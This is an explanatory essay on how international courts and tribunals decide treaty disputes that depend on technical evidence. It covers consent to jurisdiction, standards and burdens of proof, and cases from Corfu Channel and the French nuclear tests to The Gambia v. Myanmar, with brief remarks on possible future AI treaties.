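# International courts judging treaty compliance on technical evidence

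## How a treaty dispute reaches an international court

International courts and tribunals decide legal disputes between states, many of which are about whether a state has broken a treaty. Some of these disputes depend on a technical fact, such as how much mercury a factory put into a shared river or how many fish a stock can lose and still recover. The judges who decide them are lawyers. The Statute that established the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, requires each judge to be qualified for the highest judicial office at home or to be a recognised expert in international law, but it does not require any knowledge of science. Governments still bring such cases, and draft treaties on artificial intelligence (AI) could lead to more of them, for example over how much computation a state's laboratories used to train a system.

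How well judges cope depends a good deal on procedure, which settles who can sue and what evidence the court can get hold of.

### The courts

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) in The Hague has fifteen judges, no two of the same nationality, whom the UN General Assembly and Security Council elect for nine-year terms. A state that has no judge of its own nationality on the bench may pick a "judge ad hoc" for the case, who votes like the others. Only states can be parties, and the Court can hear any question of international law they agree to put to it.

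The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), in Hamburg, has a narrower remit than the International Court of Justice (ICJ). The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea created it, and its 21 judges mostly hear disputes about that convention, which covers fishing, pollution and seabed mining, among other things. A state that joins the convention agrees in advance that another member can bring most disputes about it for a binding decision. It may state a preference for ITLOS, the ICJ or arbitration, and if the two sides have chosen differently, the case normally goes to arbitration.

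An arbitral tribunal exists for one dispute only. The two states usually choose some of the arbitrators, agree on the rules, and pay the costs. They can also keep much of the proceedings private, which matters when the evidence is commercially or militarily sensitive.

World Trade Organization (WTO) panels, normally made up of three people, hear complaints that a government's trade measure breaks WTO rules. They often face technical questions, because a government that bans a food import on health grounds may have to show scientific support for the ban. A member cannot on its own block the creation of a panel against it, so by joining the WTO it consents to having such complaints heard.

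### Consent, and three ways of giving it

A state has to answer a claim at the ICJ only if it has agreed to the Court's jurisdiction. The Congressional Research Service's *The Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ)* (2025), a briefing for the US Congress, gives a simple account of the three ways states can agree.

Two states can sign a special agreement to send an existing dispute to the International Court of Justice, as the United States and Canada did in 1981 over a maritime boundary. According to the Court's *Cases* page, a slash in a case's official title marks this route (Indonesia/Malaysia), while "v." marks a case that one state began alone (Cameroon v. Nigeria). Once a dispute has started, however, a government that expects the evidence to go against it has little reason to sign a special agreement.

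A compromissory clause is an article in a treaty that sends disputes about that treaty to a named court. States agree to it when they join the treaty, before a dispute arises. More than 300 treaties give the International Court of Justice (ICJ) jurisdiction in this way. Under such a clause, the Court can rule only on disputes about that treaty, even if the respondent may also have broken other rules.

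The broadest form of consent is an optional clause declaration, by which a state accepts the Court's jurisdiction in general in disputes with any other state that has done the same. Of the 193 UN members, 75 have a declaration in force. States can attach exceptions, called reservations, and can withdraw, as the United States did in 1985 after accepting in 1946. Under the Statute, these declarations can cover disputes over "the existence of any fact which, if established, would constitute a breach", so the Court can hear a purely factual dispute.

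Applicants often plead more than one basis for jurisdiction. When Nicaragua sued Germany at the International Court of Justice in March 2024 over arms for Israel, it invoked both states' declarations accepting the Court's jurisdiction and the disputes clause in the Genocide Convention. A state with no basis for jurisdiction may still file and hope that the other state consents. Under its Rules, the Court then forwards the application to that state and does nothing more until it consents. If the parties disagree about whether consent exists, the Court decides.

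This process applies to contentious cases, which are disputes between states that end in a judgment. The judgment binds the parties for that case only, and they cannot appeal. The ICJ also gives advisory opinions, which are non-binding answers to legal questions from the General Assembly, the Security Council or another authorised UN body. These do not require any state's consent, and many states can take part. After the General Assembly asked in 2023 about states' duties on climate change, 91 states and other entities filed statements, more than in any earlier advisory proceeding. The Court's opinion, given in July 2025, addressed the duties of states in general but did not decide whether any particular country had broken them. A government that wants such a ruling normally needs a contentious case.

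### One case from application to remedies

The Gambia v. Myanmar, which the ICJ decided on 19 November 2026, passed through every stage. The case concerned mass violence against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar, rather than engineering, but the Court had to weigh expert testimony and investigators' reports about events on the respondent's own territory, and a dispute about a river or a reactor would follow the same procedure. The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), a UN body that gathers evidence of crimes in the country, has published a chronology in *ICJ – The Gambia v. Myanmar*.

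The Gambia filed its application against Myanmar on 11 November 2019, with the backing of the 57 members of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation. An application must identify the respondent, the legal basis for jurisdiction and the claim, and briefly state the facts. The Gambia based jurisdiction on a compromissory clause, Article IX of the Genocide Convention, which Myanmar ratified in 1956.

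The Gambia also asked for provisional measures, which are interim orders under Article 41 of the Statute that protect the rights of either side until the final judgment. A request for them takes priority over all the Court's other cases. The judges consider whether the rights claimed are plausible and whether there is an urgent risk of irreparable harm, but do not yet decide whether anyone has broken the treaty. On 23 January 2020, ten weeks after the application, the Court ordered Myanmar to do everything in its power to prevent genocidal acts, to preserve evidence and to report regularly. Such orders bind the parties, as the Court held in 2001 in a case between Germany and the United States.

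Myanmar then raised preliminary objections, which are arguments that the Court should not hear the case at all. A respondent must raise them no later than three months after the applicant's first written pleading, and work on the merits stops until the Court has ruled on them. Myanmar argued, among other things, that The Gambia, a West African country, had suffered no injury. The International Court of Justice rejected the objections in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2022). It held that every party to the Genocide Convention shares a common interest in seeing the others keep it, so The Gambia did not need to be a victim. That reasoning would matter a great deal for any other treaty whose breach injures no particular state, though a court would have to find the same kind of common interest in the text.

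The written stage then resumed. The applicant files a Memorial, which sets out the facts, the law and what it wants the Court to declare, and the respondent files a Counter-Memorial, which must admit or deny the facts alleged. The Court can allow a second round, as it did here, with The Gambia's Reply due in May 2024 and Myanmar's Rejoinder filed that December. Parties submit most technical evidence at this stage, as annexes. Once the written stage has closed, a party can add a document only if the other side consents or the Court considers the document necessary. Eleven other states also joined the case under Article 63 of the Statute, which gives every member of a treaty the right to argue about what the treaty means. States that use this right are also bound by the Court's interpretation.

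Hearings ran from 12 to 29 January 2026. The Gambia called three witnesses and an expert, and Myanmar called one witness. Each side must announce its witnesses and experts in advance, along with the points they will address. The witnesses and experts take an oath, and then lawyers for both parties and the judges can question them.

The judges deliberated in private for almost ten months. Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026) reports that the Court found, by nine votes to six, that Myanmar had committed genocide, the first time it has held a state responsible for doing so. According to Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026), the judges rejected The Gambia's claim that Myanmar had publicly incited private individuals to genocide, but found that Myanmar had failed to preserve evidence as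 the 2020 order required.

The Court ordered Myanmar to end its continuing breaches, guarantee that they would not recur and let displaced Rohingya return safely. Myanmar has two years to report on what it has done, and the Court left the amount of compensation to a later phase. According to AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026), Myanmar's government called the ruling unfair the next day, and a judgment does not ensure that a state will obey it. The whole process took seven years and eight days.

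### Evidence and proof

Six articles of the ICJ's Statute set out its powers over evidence. The Court makes the arrangements for taking evidence (Article 48). It can ask the parties for any document or explanation, even before the hearing, and if a party refuses, the Court takes "formal note" of the refusal (Article 49). It can commission an inquiry or an expert opinion from any person or organisation it selects (Article 50). Article 51 covers questions to witnesses and experts, and Article 52 lets the Court refuse late evidence. Under Article 53, if one side does not appear, the other can ask for a decision in its favour, but the judges must first be satisfied that the claim is well founded in fact and law. Under its Rules, the Court can also visit a site, and the parties can comment on any court-appointed expert's report.

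These articles give the Court little power to compel states. It has no police or search warrants, and a formal note is a fairly mild consequence. The articles also contain no test for when a fact counts as proved, so the judges have had to develop one themselves. Three ideas in their case law are easy to mix up, and a hypothetical example helps to separate them. Suppose a treaty lets each state put 10 kilograms of mercury a year into a shared river, and the downstream state says that its neighbour has put in more.

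The burden of proof determines which side must establish a fact. If nobody has reliable measurements, the downstream state loses because it made the allegation. *Proving Genocide*, Just Security's analysis of the Myanmar case, explains that when a respondent is silent, the Court examines whether the applicant's own evidence is good enough rather than simply accepting the claim.

The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be. Suppose the downstream state's scientists estimate the discharge at 11 kilograms, with a standard error of 2. If the errors follow a bell curve and the judges have no other evidence, there is about a 69% chance that the true figure exceeds the 10-kilogram limit. A court that asks which version is more likely would find a breach, but one that must be fully convinced would not. In the Myanmar case, the ICJ kept to the stricter standard. The law firm Akin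 notes in *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026) that allegations of genocide need evidence that is "fully conclusive".

The standard of review, or how closely judges examine a state's decision, matters when the treaty leaves that decision to the state. Suppose the treaty had no 10-kilogram limit and only required each state to set a limit supported by science, and the upstream state chose 15 kilograms. The judges could work out the right limit themselves, or they could check only whether the state had coherent scientific reasons for 15, even if other scientists would have picked 8. On the same evidence, the downstream state might win under the first approach and lose under the second. Choosing the standard of review was a central difficulty in the ICJ's 2014 judgment on Japanese whaling.

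In practice, the difficult part is often deciding how far to trust each piece of evidence. As a rough indication, the table of contents of the International Court of Justice's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) shows one paragraph on the burden of proof, one on the standard of proof, and 49 on the weight of different kinds of evidence.

### Where technical treaties strain the procedure

The first difficulty is that the accused state usually holds the important evidence. It owns the factory, keeps the logs and controls access to the site. During the January 2026 hearings, The Gambia's lawyers accused Myanmar of deliberately destroying evidence, according to the Gambian newspaper The Standard's *Gambia accuses Myanmar of hiding genocide evidence* (2026). The Court could respond only with the tools just described.

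Outside investigation largely overcame the problems with evidence in that case. The IIMM gave both parties 40 detailed witness statements and nine analytical reports, on matters from hate speech on Facebook to the destruction of Rohingya land and property. The IIMM says the judges gave considerable weight to the statements and to six of the reports because of its demanding methods. It has an interest in saying so, but the judgment does have a separate heading for its reports. Few treaty disputes have a standing UN body of this kind, and in a dispute about an industrial process there may be no measurements from outside the state that runs it.

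Outside findings may also rest on a lower standard of proof than the Court's. An earlier UN fact-finding mission had used one, and Myanmar argued that for this reason "no reliance can be placed" on its conclusions. Before the judgment came out, *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026), on the international-law blog Opinio Juris, proposed using the mission's reports to find patterns and leads, then requiring testimony, satellite images and documents that together meet the Court's standard. That seems right, and it also applies to technical inspectorates. An inspector's report that a breach is "likely" may justify sending more inspectors and still be too weak for a judgment.

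The parties choose the experts, and the experts disagree. On the number of deaths in Myanmar, for example, the UN mission's widely cited figure was 10,000, while The Gambia's counsel told the Court that some expert projections were more than double that. Judges can notice when a specialist contradicts himself or dodges a question, but they are much less able to tell which of two careful specialists has the better statistical model. Article 50 lets them bring in their own adviser, but then someone who is not a judge may end up deciding the case.

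Treaty drafters often leave words undefined, sometimes because the negotiators could not agree on a definition. The Genocide Convention covers intent to destroy a group "in whole or in part" without specifying a number, and the Court spent seven paragraphs in 2026 on what "in part" means. Scientific vocabulary adds to the problem, since "significant" harm means different things to a statistician and a diplomat. Judges who adopt the scientists' meaning let expert witnesses decide part of the legal question, while judges who define the term themselves may draw a line that no working scientist would recognise.

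## Whether courts will hear disputes about weapons and national security

Judges weigh technical evidence only if a case gets past the preliminary stage, and cases about nuclear weapons have not. Australia, New Zealand and the Marshall Islands have all sued nuclear powers at the ICJ over radioactive fallout or disarmament, but the Court has never reached a final judgment on whether any of those powers broke the law. It ended the cases on grounds that would apply equally to disputes unrelated to weapons, such as those about fishing or factories.

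### The French tests in the Pacific

France exploded nuclear devices in the atmosphere every year but one from 1966 to 1972, mostly at Mururoa, an atoll in French Polynesia about 6,000 kilometres east of mainland Australia. Australia and New Zealand sued in May 1973. France had not joined the 1963 treaty that banned atmospheric tests, so Australia relied on general international law. It argued, among other things, that depositing fallout on its territory without its consent violated its sovereignty.

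France contested the Court's jurisdiction from the start. Australia relied on the General Act of 1928, a League of Nations-era treaty on settling disputes, and on both states' optional clause declarations. France answered by letter that the General Act had lapsed with the League and that its own declaration excluded "disputes concerning activities connected with national defence". Australia doubted that developing nuclear weapons counted as national defence, and argued that the exception was invalid if France alone could decide what it covered. France appointed no representative, asked the Court to drop the case and stayed away from every hearing.

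*Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* (1973), an order for provisional measures by the International Court of Justice, shows how little scientific proof the Court requires at the interim stage. The Court needed only a basis for jurisdiction that seemed to exist at first sight, and it thought Australia had one. Australia alleged that the tests had left measurable radioactive material in food and in people. France pointed to reports by Australia's own National Radiation Advisory Committee, which all concluded from 1967 to 1972 that the fallout did not endanger Australians' health. France also asked which rule of law set a limit on atomic pollution. Without choosing between the two accounts, the judges found that the information before them, including UN scientific reports, did not "exclude the possibility that damage to Australia might be shown" and that it might be irreparable. By eight votes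 to six, they told France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on Australia.

The International Court of Justice (1973) made a similar order for New Zealand. France then held two more series of atmospheric tests, in the summers of 1973 and 1974.

Meanwhile, on 8 June 1974, the French President's office announced that France would be able to move its tests underground after that summer's series. Two days later the French embassy told New Zealand that the coming atmospheric tests would, "in the normal course of events", be the last. The President told a press conference in July that this round would be the last, and in October the defence minister said twice, without that qualification, that there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975.

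France's public statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere ended the International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* (1974). The Court concluded that Australia wanted the tests to stop, rather than a ruling that they were unlawful. It then held that a state can bind itself by a public statement if it intends to be bound, even if no other state replies or accepts. France was therefore legally obliged to stop its atmospheric tests. Because this resolved the dispute, the Court found by nine votes to six that the claim "no longer has any object" and that it had nothing left to decide.

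This reasoning has weak points. Australia had asked the Court both to declare further tests unlawful and to forbid them, and four of the dissenters objected jointly that the majority had rewritten the claim. Most of the French statements came after the hearings closed in July, and the Court decided not to reopen them. In September, Australia's Attorney-General had told the Senate that France had given his country no protection "in legal terms". The majority replied that it had to form its own view of what France meant. France kept its promise to stop atmospheric tests, so Australia got most of what it had asked for. But the Court never decided whether a measurable but possibly harmless dose of fallout breaks any rule, the question that would have required scientific evidence.

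### New Zealand's attempt to reopen the case

The 1974 judgments allowed the applicant to ask the Court to examine the situation again if anything affected their "basis". This mattered because France had withdrawn from both the General Act and the optional clause in January 1974, which left New Zealand without an obvious way to start a new case.

In June 1995 France announced eight more tests, this time underground, to begin that September. New Zealand went back to the Court on 21 August, saying scientific evidence showed that underground tests at Mururoa and the neighbouring atoll of Fangataufa had already contaminated the sea to some extent and risked contaminating it further. It also argued that France had to assess the environmental impact before testing and, under the precautionary principle, show that no radioactive material would escape.

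The Court asked the two governments only whether the request fell within the passage of the 1974 judgment that allowed New Zealand to return to the Court. The International Court of Justice's *Request for an Examination of the Situation* (1995) held, by twelve votes to three, that it did not. The 1974 judgment was based on France's promise about tests in the atmosphere, so only new atmospheric tests could affect that basis. New Zealand argued that the judges would not have treated the promise as enough in 1974 if they had known that underground tests could also contaminate the ocean. That is a reasonable point about science that changes after a judgment, but the Court said it could not now reconsider whether New Zealand's original aims had been wider. It did not consider the evidence about the atolls.

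New Zealand's prime minister, Jim Bolger, called it "a decision on purely technical grounds", Andrew Kelly reported for Reuters. France held six of the eight tests and stopped in January 1996.

### The 1996 advisory opinion

The Court can give an advisory opinion without states' consent, and in the 1990s campaigners against nuclear weapons persuaded two UN bodies to ask for one. The World Health Organization (WHO) asked whether using nuclear weapons would breach states' obligations, given the effects on health and the environment. The Court refused to answer, by eleven votes to three, because the legality of using the weapons lay outside the WHO's field of work, whatever the medical consequences. The General Assembly, which had a wider remit, asked whether international law permitted the threat or use of nuclear weapons "in any circumstance".

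Several governments urged the Court not to answer this question either. They said it was political and that answering it would force judges to speculate about weapons and scenarios. The Court voted thirteen to one to answer, with only Judge Shigeru Oda of Japan against. It said that a question can have political aspects and still be a legal one, and that it did not expect to have to study different types of weapon or evaluate disputed technological and strategic information.

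On 8 July 1996 the judges of the International Court of Justice agreed unanimously that any use of nuclear weapons must respect the law of armed conflict, which requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and forbids unnecessary suffering. By eleven to three, they found no comprehensive ban on the weapons. They split seven to seven on the central paragraph, which passed on the President's casting vote. In it, the Court said that using nuclear weapons would "generally" be contrary to the law of armed conflict, but that it could not conclude definitively whether their use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with the survival of a state at stake. Three of the seven who voted against thought that the weapons were always unlawful, while others objected that a court should not leave a question of law unanswered.

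The Court could not reach a firm conclusion partly because it lacked technical facts. Some nuclear states argued that a small, "clean" weapon, used against warships at sea, for instance, could spare civilians. The Court accepted in general terms that the blast, heat and radiation of nuclear weapons cannot be contained in space or time, but it did not find out whether this was equally true of the smallest ones. It observed that no government had described the precise circumstances that would justify using such a weapon, or shown that its use would not escalate, and that it therefore lacked a sufficient basis to judge the argument. The judges had avoided the technical questions at the start, and no party has a burden of proof in an advisory case, so nobody had to supply the missing information.

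The judges also agreed unanimously that states are obliged to pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament in good faith and bring them to a conclusion. The next set of cases started from that finding.

### The Marshall Islands cases

The United States repeatedly tested nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958, while it administered the islands for the United Nations. On 24 April 2014 the Marshall Islands filed nine applications, one against each state that has nuclear weapons, according to the law firm Fietta in *ICJ declines jurisdiction in Marshall Islands nuclear weapons cases*. The Marshall Islands claimed that these states had failed to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, as Article VI of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires. India and Pakistan have never joined the treaty, so the claims against them rested on customary law, the unwritten rules that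 bind states generally.

Only three of the nine states, the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan, had to answer the case, because they had declarations in force accepting the Court's jurisdiction (The Diplomat, *No Luck for Marshall Islands in Nuclear Disarmament Case*, 2016). The other six had no such declaration, and none of them consented.

In *Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race* (2016), the United Kingdom raised five preliminary objections to the Marshall Islands' case. The International Court of Justice upheld one, that no "dispute" had existed on the day the Marshall Islands filed, and did not need to rule on the others. The term comes from the Court's Statute, and earlier cases had defined it as a disagreement on a point of law or fact in which one side positively opposes the other's claim. The 2016 judgment added that the evidence must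 show that the respondent "was aware, or could not have been unaware" of that opposition.

To show that a dispute existed, the Marshall Islands relied mainly on two speeches. In September 2013 its foreign minister urged all nuclear states to intensify their disarmament efforts, which the Court read as encouragement rather than accusation. In February 2014, at a conference in Nayarit, Mexico, its delegate said that states with nuclear arsenals were "failing to fulfil their legal obligations". But the United Kingdom did not attend, the conference was about the humanitarian effects of the weapons, and the speech did not specify what the British had done wrong. The two states' opposing votes on a General Assembly resolution did not help, since a resolution contains many propositions and a vote does not show a state's view on each. The application could not create the dispute either, because the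 respondent would then have had no chance to react before being sued.

The judges of the International Court of Justice split eight to eight on the British objection, and the President's casting vote upheld it. The court reached the same result in the Indian and Pakistani cases, each by nine votes to seven. Six of the eight judges in the British majority were nationals of countries with nuclear weapons (France, the United Kingdom, China, the United States, India and Russia), and no judge from such a country voted the other way. Lawyers trained in those countries may simply share a view of the law, so this pattern does not prove bias, but a government thinking of suing a nuclear power would notice it.

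Judge James Crawford of Australia wrote in his dissenting opinion that the Court had never before rejected a whole case because no dispute existed when the applicant filed. He argued that earlier judgments had mentioned a respondent's awareness as a fact without requiring it. He also relied on the principle, from a 1924 case, that the Court should overlook a defect the applicant could cure by filing again. Judge Julia Sebutinde, in her separate opinion, called the new condition "formalistic and alien" to the case law. Judge Dalveer Bhandari voted with the majority but wrote in his separate opinion that it should have put less weight on awareness and ruled on the other objections too.

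Crawford's argument about precedent is stronger, but the requirement is easy to satisfy. The Court noted that senior British officials had visited the Marshall Islands before the case and that nobody had raised the matter with them. The Gambia, by contrast, sent Myanmar a diplomatic note a month before it sued, and the Court relied on that note in 2022 when it found that a dispute existed. A warning letter creates a problem when the breach is secret. A state that suspects its neighbour of running a hidden laboratory has to describe the suspected conduct fairly precisely before it files, which gives the neighbour time to clear out the laboratory.

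In February 2017 the United Kingdom amended its declaration to exclude any claim of which the other state had not given it written notice at least six months in advance. It also excluded disputes connected with nuclear disarmament or nuclear weapons, unless all the other nuclear-weapon states in the NPT had consented to the Court's jurisdiction and were parties to the same case. No applicant is likely to meet that condition. Pakistan followed in March 2017 with an exception for all matters related to its national security. Other governments have also narrowed or withdrawn their consent after a case they disliked. The United States withdrew its consent in 1985 after Nicaragua sued it, and Japan excluded disputes over marine life in 2015.

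### Dispute clauses in arms control treaties

A compromissory clause is harder to escape because a state usually has to leave the whole treaty to do so. Arms control negotiators have mostly avoided giving courts this kind of jurisdiction.

| Treaty | Who examines an alleged breach | Role for a court |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Inspectors and Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | None in the treaty |
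| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Inspectors and Executive Council of the treaty's own organisation | ICJ, if both sides agree |
| Nuclear test ban treaty (1996, not in force) | Inspectors and Executive Council of the treaty's own organisation | ICJ, if both sides agree |
| US-Soviet and US-Russian treaties | A joint commission of the two governments | None |

The Chemical Weapons Convention and the test ban treaty let states take a dispute to the ICJ if both agree, but this provision adds almost nothing because they could do so without it. Both treaties also let their governing bodies ask the Court for an advisory opinion on a legal question, if the General Assembly authorises them. Such an opinion could settle what a word like "production" means, but it would be poorly suited to establishing what happened in a particular factory.

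Canada and the Netherlands avoided this problem in 2023. They sued Syria at the ICJ under the Convention against Torture, which has a compromissory clause, and included the use of chemical weapons among the acts of torture they alleged. This approach works only when the forbidden weapon has hurt people in a way that another treaty covers, so illegal stockpiling would not qualify.

The NPT leaves inspection to the IAEA, and each state without nuclear weapons signs a separate safeguards agreement with the agency. Under the standard agreement, either side can take most disagreements to arbitration. But arbitrators cannot hear disputes over a finding by the agency's Board that it cannot verify that nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use. The Board reports non-compliance to the UN Security Council instead.

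The bilateral treaties have only consultative commissions, in which officials from the two governments meet in private and try to resolve doubts about compliance. Their record is mixed. The 1972 treaty on missile defences allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's borders, facing outwards. In 1983 the United States found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted, but admitted the violation in 1989 and dismantled the radar. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States later accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that could fly further than 500 kilometres, while Russia put its maximum range at 480. The commission did not resolve the question, and the United States left the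 treaty in 2019.

A tribunal could determine a missile's range if both sides handed over flight data. Neither government had agreed to that, and each would have had to reveal something about its missiles or how it monitored the other's. Drafters of AI treaties have to choose among the same approaches to settling disputes.

### Are security disputes unsuited to judges?

Courts in the United States refuse to decide "political questions", which they think belong to the elected branches of government. Some governments and scholars think international courts should treat national security similarly. They say that judges cannot weigh deterrence or see secret evidence, and that a state will not obey a ruling it thinks endangers its survival.

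The ICJ has never accepted a rule that it must decline political disputes. In 1980, after Iranian militants had seized the US embassy in Tehran, it said that disputes between sovereign states usually arise in a political context and that this is no reason to decline them. In its 1974 judgment on the French nuclear tests, it denied that it could pick the cases "it feels suitable for judgment". In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, it gave the same answer to governments that did not want it to issue an opinion.

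Critics reply that the outcomes matter more than the doctrine. Alberto Alvarez-Jimenez, a legal scholar at the University of Waikato in New Zealand, wrote in *The International Law Gaze* that the Court "bowed to nuclear weapons States" in 2016, and he linked that judgment to the one in 1974. The pattern he describes is real but has exceptions. The Court ruled against France in 1973 and found most uses of nuclear weapons unlawful in 1996, though the first ruling was provisional and the second was a non-binding opinion. The close votes also count against a settled policy, because one more vote in 2016 would have rejected Britain's objection that no dispute existed.

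The 2016 cases support one argument for keeping judges out. Judge Peter Tomka of Slovakia thought that a dispute existed, but according to The Wire he concluded that the Court lacked jurisdiction in the Indian case because of the position of the other nuclear powers. Keeping a promise to negotiate depends on what the other states do, so a court can hardly blame one state for failed talks while most of the others are absent. This reasoning does not apply to fixed limits. If a treaty caps each state's stock of some material, a judge can decide whether one state exceeded its cap without hearing from the rest.

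The worry that states will disobey the Court also has some basis, since France tested nuclear weapons through the summer of 1973 despite the Court's order. The objection about secret evidence is harder to assess, because no nuclear case got far enough to test it. The ICJ did face secret evidence in its first contentious case, which was about naval mines that had damaged two British warships off Albania. Britain refused to hand over some of its naval orders, saying they were secret, and the Court decided the case anyway.

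## How much proof is required, and what may be inferred from missing evidence

In the case about the naval mines off Albania, the ICJ had to decide how sure it must be of a fact, and what it may conclude when one side holds the evidence. Its Statute has no rule on either question, and its judges come from different legal traditions. English-trained lawyers require proof beyond reasonable doubt for crimes and proof on the balance of probabilities for ordinary lawsuits, while many continental European lawyers ask only whether the judge is convinced. The Court has never formally adopted either approach. It sets the standard case by case, and generally requires more certainty for more serious accusations.

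### The mines in the Corfu Channel

On 22 October 1946 a British squadron sailed through the strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. The strait had earlier been swept for mines, but the destroyer *Saumarez* hit one in Albanian waters, and the *Volage* hit another while helping her. Forty-five sailors died. Three weeks later British minesweepers returned without Albania's permission and found 22 moored mines of a German type.

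In *Corfu Channel* (1949), Britain alleged that two Yugoslav ships had laid mines in the channel with Albania's connivance. Its main witness, a former Yugoslav naval officer, said he had seen ships loading mines at the port of Šibenik. The judges held that a charge "of such exceptional gravity" against a state required more certainty than his uncorroborated account could give them, and they never determined who laid the mines.

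Britain argued, as a fallback, that Albania must have known about the minefield and had failed to warn shipping. Albania held any direct proof of this. The Court held that a state's control of its territory neither proves that it knew what happened there nor shifts the burden of proof. But because that control often prevents the victim from getting direct proof, the victim "should be allowed a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". The inferences still had to leave no room for reasonable doubt.

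The judges then considered Albania's conduct. It had watched the strait closely and fired towards two British cruisers that May. After the explosions it protested strongly about the British minesweeping but not about the minelaying, although a foreign power that mined Albanian waters without consent would have gravely violated Albania's sovereignty. It also opened no judicial investigation.

The Court also wanted to know whether anyone could have laid the mines unseen. It appointed three naval officers, from Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands, as experts, and some of them went to the coast to test what lookouts could see and hear at night. The experts concluded that coastguards keeping a normal watch must have noticed the operation. No evidence supported Albania's suggestion that Greece might be responsible. By eleven votes to five, the Court found that Albania had known of the mines and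 was responsible for the deaths.

The Court was less willing to draw inferences against Britain. Albania said that the voyage had been a show of force, so the Court asked for the squadron's orders. The British agent refused to produce them, citing naval secrecy, and British officers would not answer questions about them. The Court noted the refusal but based its conclusions on what the ships had visibly done. They had sailed in line with their guns in the normal peacetime position, and the Court found the passage lawful by fourteen votes to two.

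### Evidence that was suggestive but not conclusive

In October 1987, during the Iran–Iraq War, a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a US-flagged Kuwaiti tanker. In April 1988 the warship USS *Samuel B. Roberts* struck a mine in the Gulf. After each incident the United States attacked Iranian oil platforms, and Iran sued under a 1955 treaty of friendship between the two countries. Although the United States was the respondent, it claimed self-defence, so it had to prove that Iran had attacked first.

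To show that Iran had fired the missile, the United States offered satellite pictures of launch sites, press and shipping-industry reports that blamed Iran, and a statement a Kuwaiti officer made ten years later. The Court treated the press reports as secondary evidence whose original source it could not trace, and in *Oil Platforms* (2003) it found the case unproved. The evidence on the mine was stronger, because other mines moored in the same area had serial numbers that matched known Iranian ones. But Iraq was also laying mines, and the Court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". Iran's claim also failed, on a point about the treaty's protection of commerce.

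Two judges complained that the Court had rejected the evidence without saying what would have been enough. Rosalyn Higgins of the United Kingdom thought that parties could learn little from the case law except that more serious charges need better evidence. Thomas Buergenthal of the United States asked whether the evidence was "insufficient" because it was not convincing, not overwhelming, or not proof beyond reasonable doubt. Their complaint is fair, because a government that does not know the standard cannot tell whether its satellite pictures are worth declassifying.

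In *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005), the International Court of Justice explained which kinds of evidence it trusts. The Democratic Republic of the Congo had accused Uganda of invading and looting its territory, and both sides filed many press reports, intelligence papers and witness statements. The Court said it would be cautious with material prepared for the case or coming from a single source. It preferred accounts given at the time by people with direct knowledge, and it paid particular attention to statements that went against the speaker's own state. It also gave special weight to testimony that experienced judges had already tested by cross-examination.

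That last rule worked against Uganda, because a Ugandan judicial commission had questioned Ugandan officers about the looting and the Court relied on the results. The same rules worked against the Congo's claim that Ugandan troops had joined a 1998 airborne attack on Kitona, near the Atlantic coast. Much of the evidence for that claim came from press reports, and the Court was not satisfied that it was true.

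These rules concern the source of evidence, not its scientific quality. They suit events that people witnessed but are awkward for technical evidence. A model of how a pollutant spreads is nearly always "prepared for the case", and a factory's operator has the most direct knowledge of its discharge.

### Why a graver charge needs more proof

Bosnia and Herzegovina accused Serbia of genocide in the war of 1992 to 1995. In its 2007 judgment, the International Court of Justice stated its strictest standard, under which charges of exceptional gravity need "fully conclusive" evidence and the judges must be "fully convinced". It set a slightly more flexible standard for the separate duties to prevent and punish genocide, requiring a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation.

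The Court found that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica in July 1995, when they killed more than 7,000 men and boys. It relied on findings of fact by the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which it treated as highly persuasive when made after a full trial. But it was not convinced that Serbia had directed those forces. It held Serbia responsible only for failing to prevent the genocide and to co-operate in punishing it.

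The best evidence on Serbia's role may have been the minutes of the Supreme Defence Council, which oversaw the Yugoslav army. Serbia had given them to the war crimes tribunal on condition that sensitive passages stay secret, and Bosnia saw only a version with those passages blacked out. Bosnia asked the ICJ to demand the full text under Article 49 of its Statute. The Court declined, and later observed that Bosnia had extensive other documents. It noted Bosnia's suggestion that it could draw its own conclusions from the missing passages, but did not do so.

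Vice-President Awn Al-Khasawneh of Jordan dissented. He thought that the missing passages would probably have helped answer the central questions, and that the Court should have asked for them and, if Serbia refused, either shifted the burden of proof or allowed inferences more freely. His argument is hard to answer, because the Court never asked Serbia for the passages directly and then found that Bosnia had too little proof on the matter the minutes might have covered.

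Judge Christopher Greenwood of the United Kingdom drew a different lesson from the 2007 judgment in a 2010 case, in which Argentina complained that a pulp mill in Uruguay polluted their shared river. Greenwood (2010), in *Separate opinion of Judge Greenwood*, reasoned that if genocide needs proof at a level "appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation", less serious allegations need less proof. He added that the higher standard would make it "all but impossible" for a state to meet its burden of proof in environmental disputes. He would have required Argentina to prove its facts only on the balance of probabilities, and he thought it had failed to do even that. The majority discussed the burden of proof but did not say what standard of proof applied.

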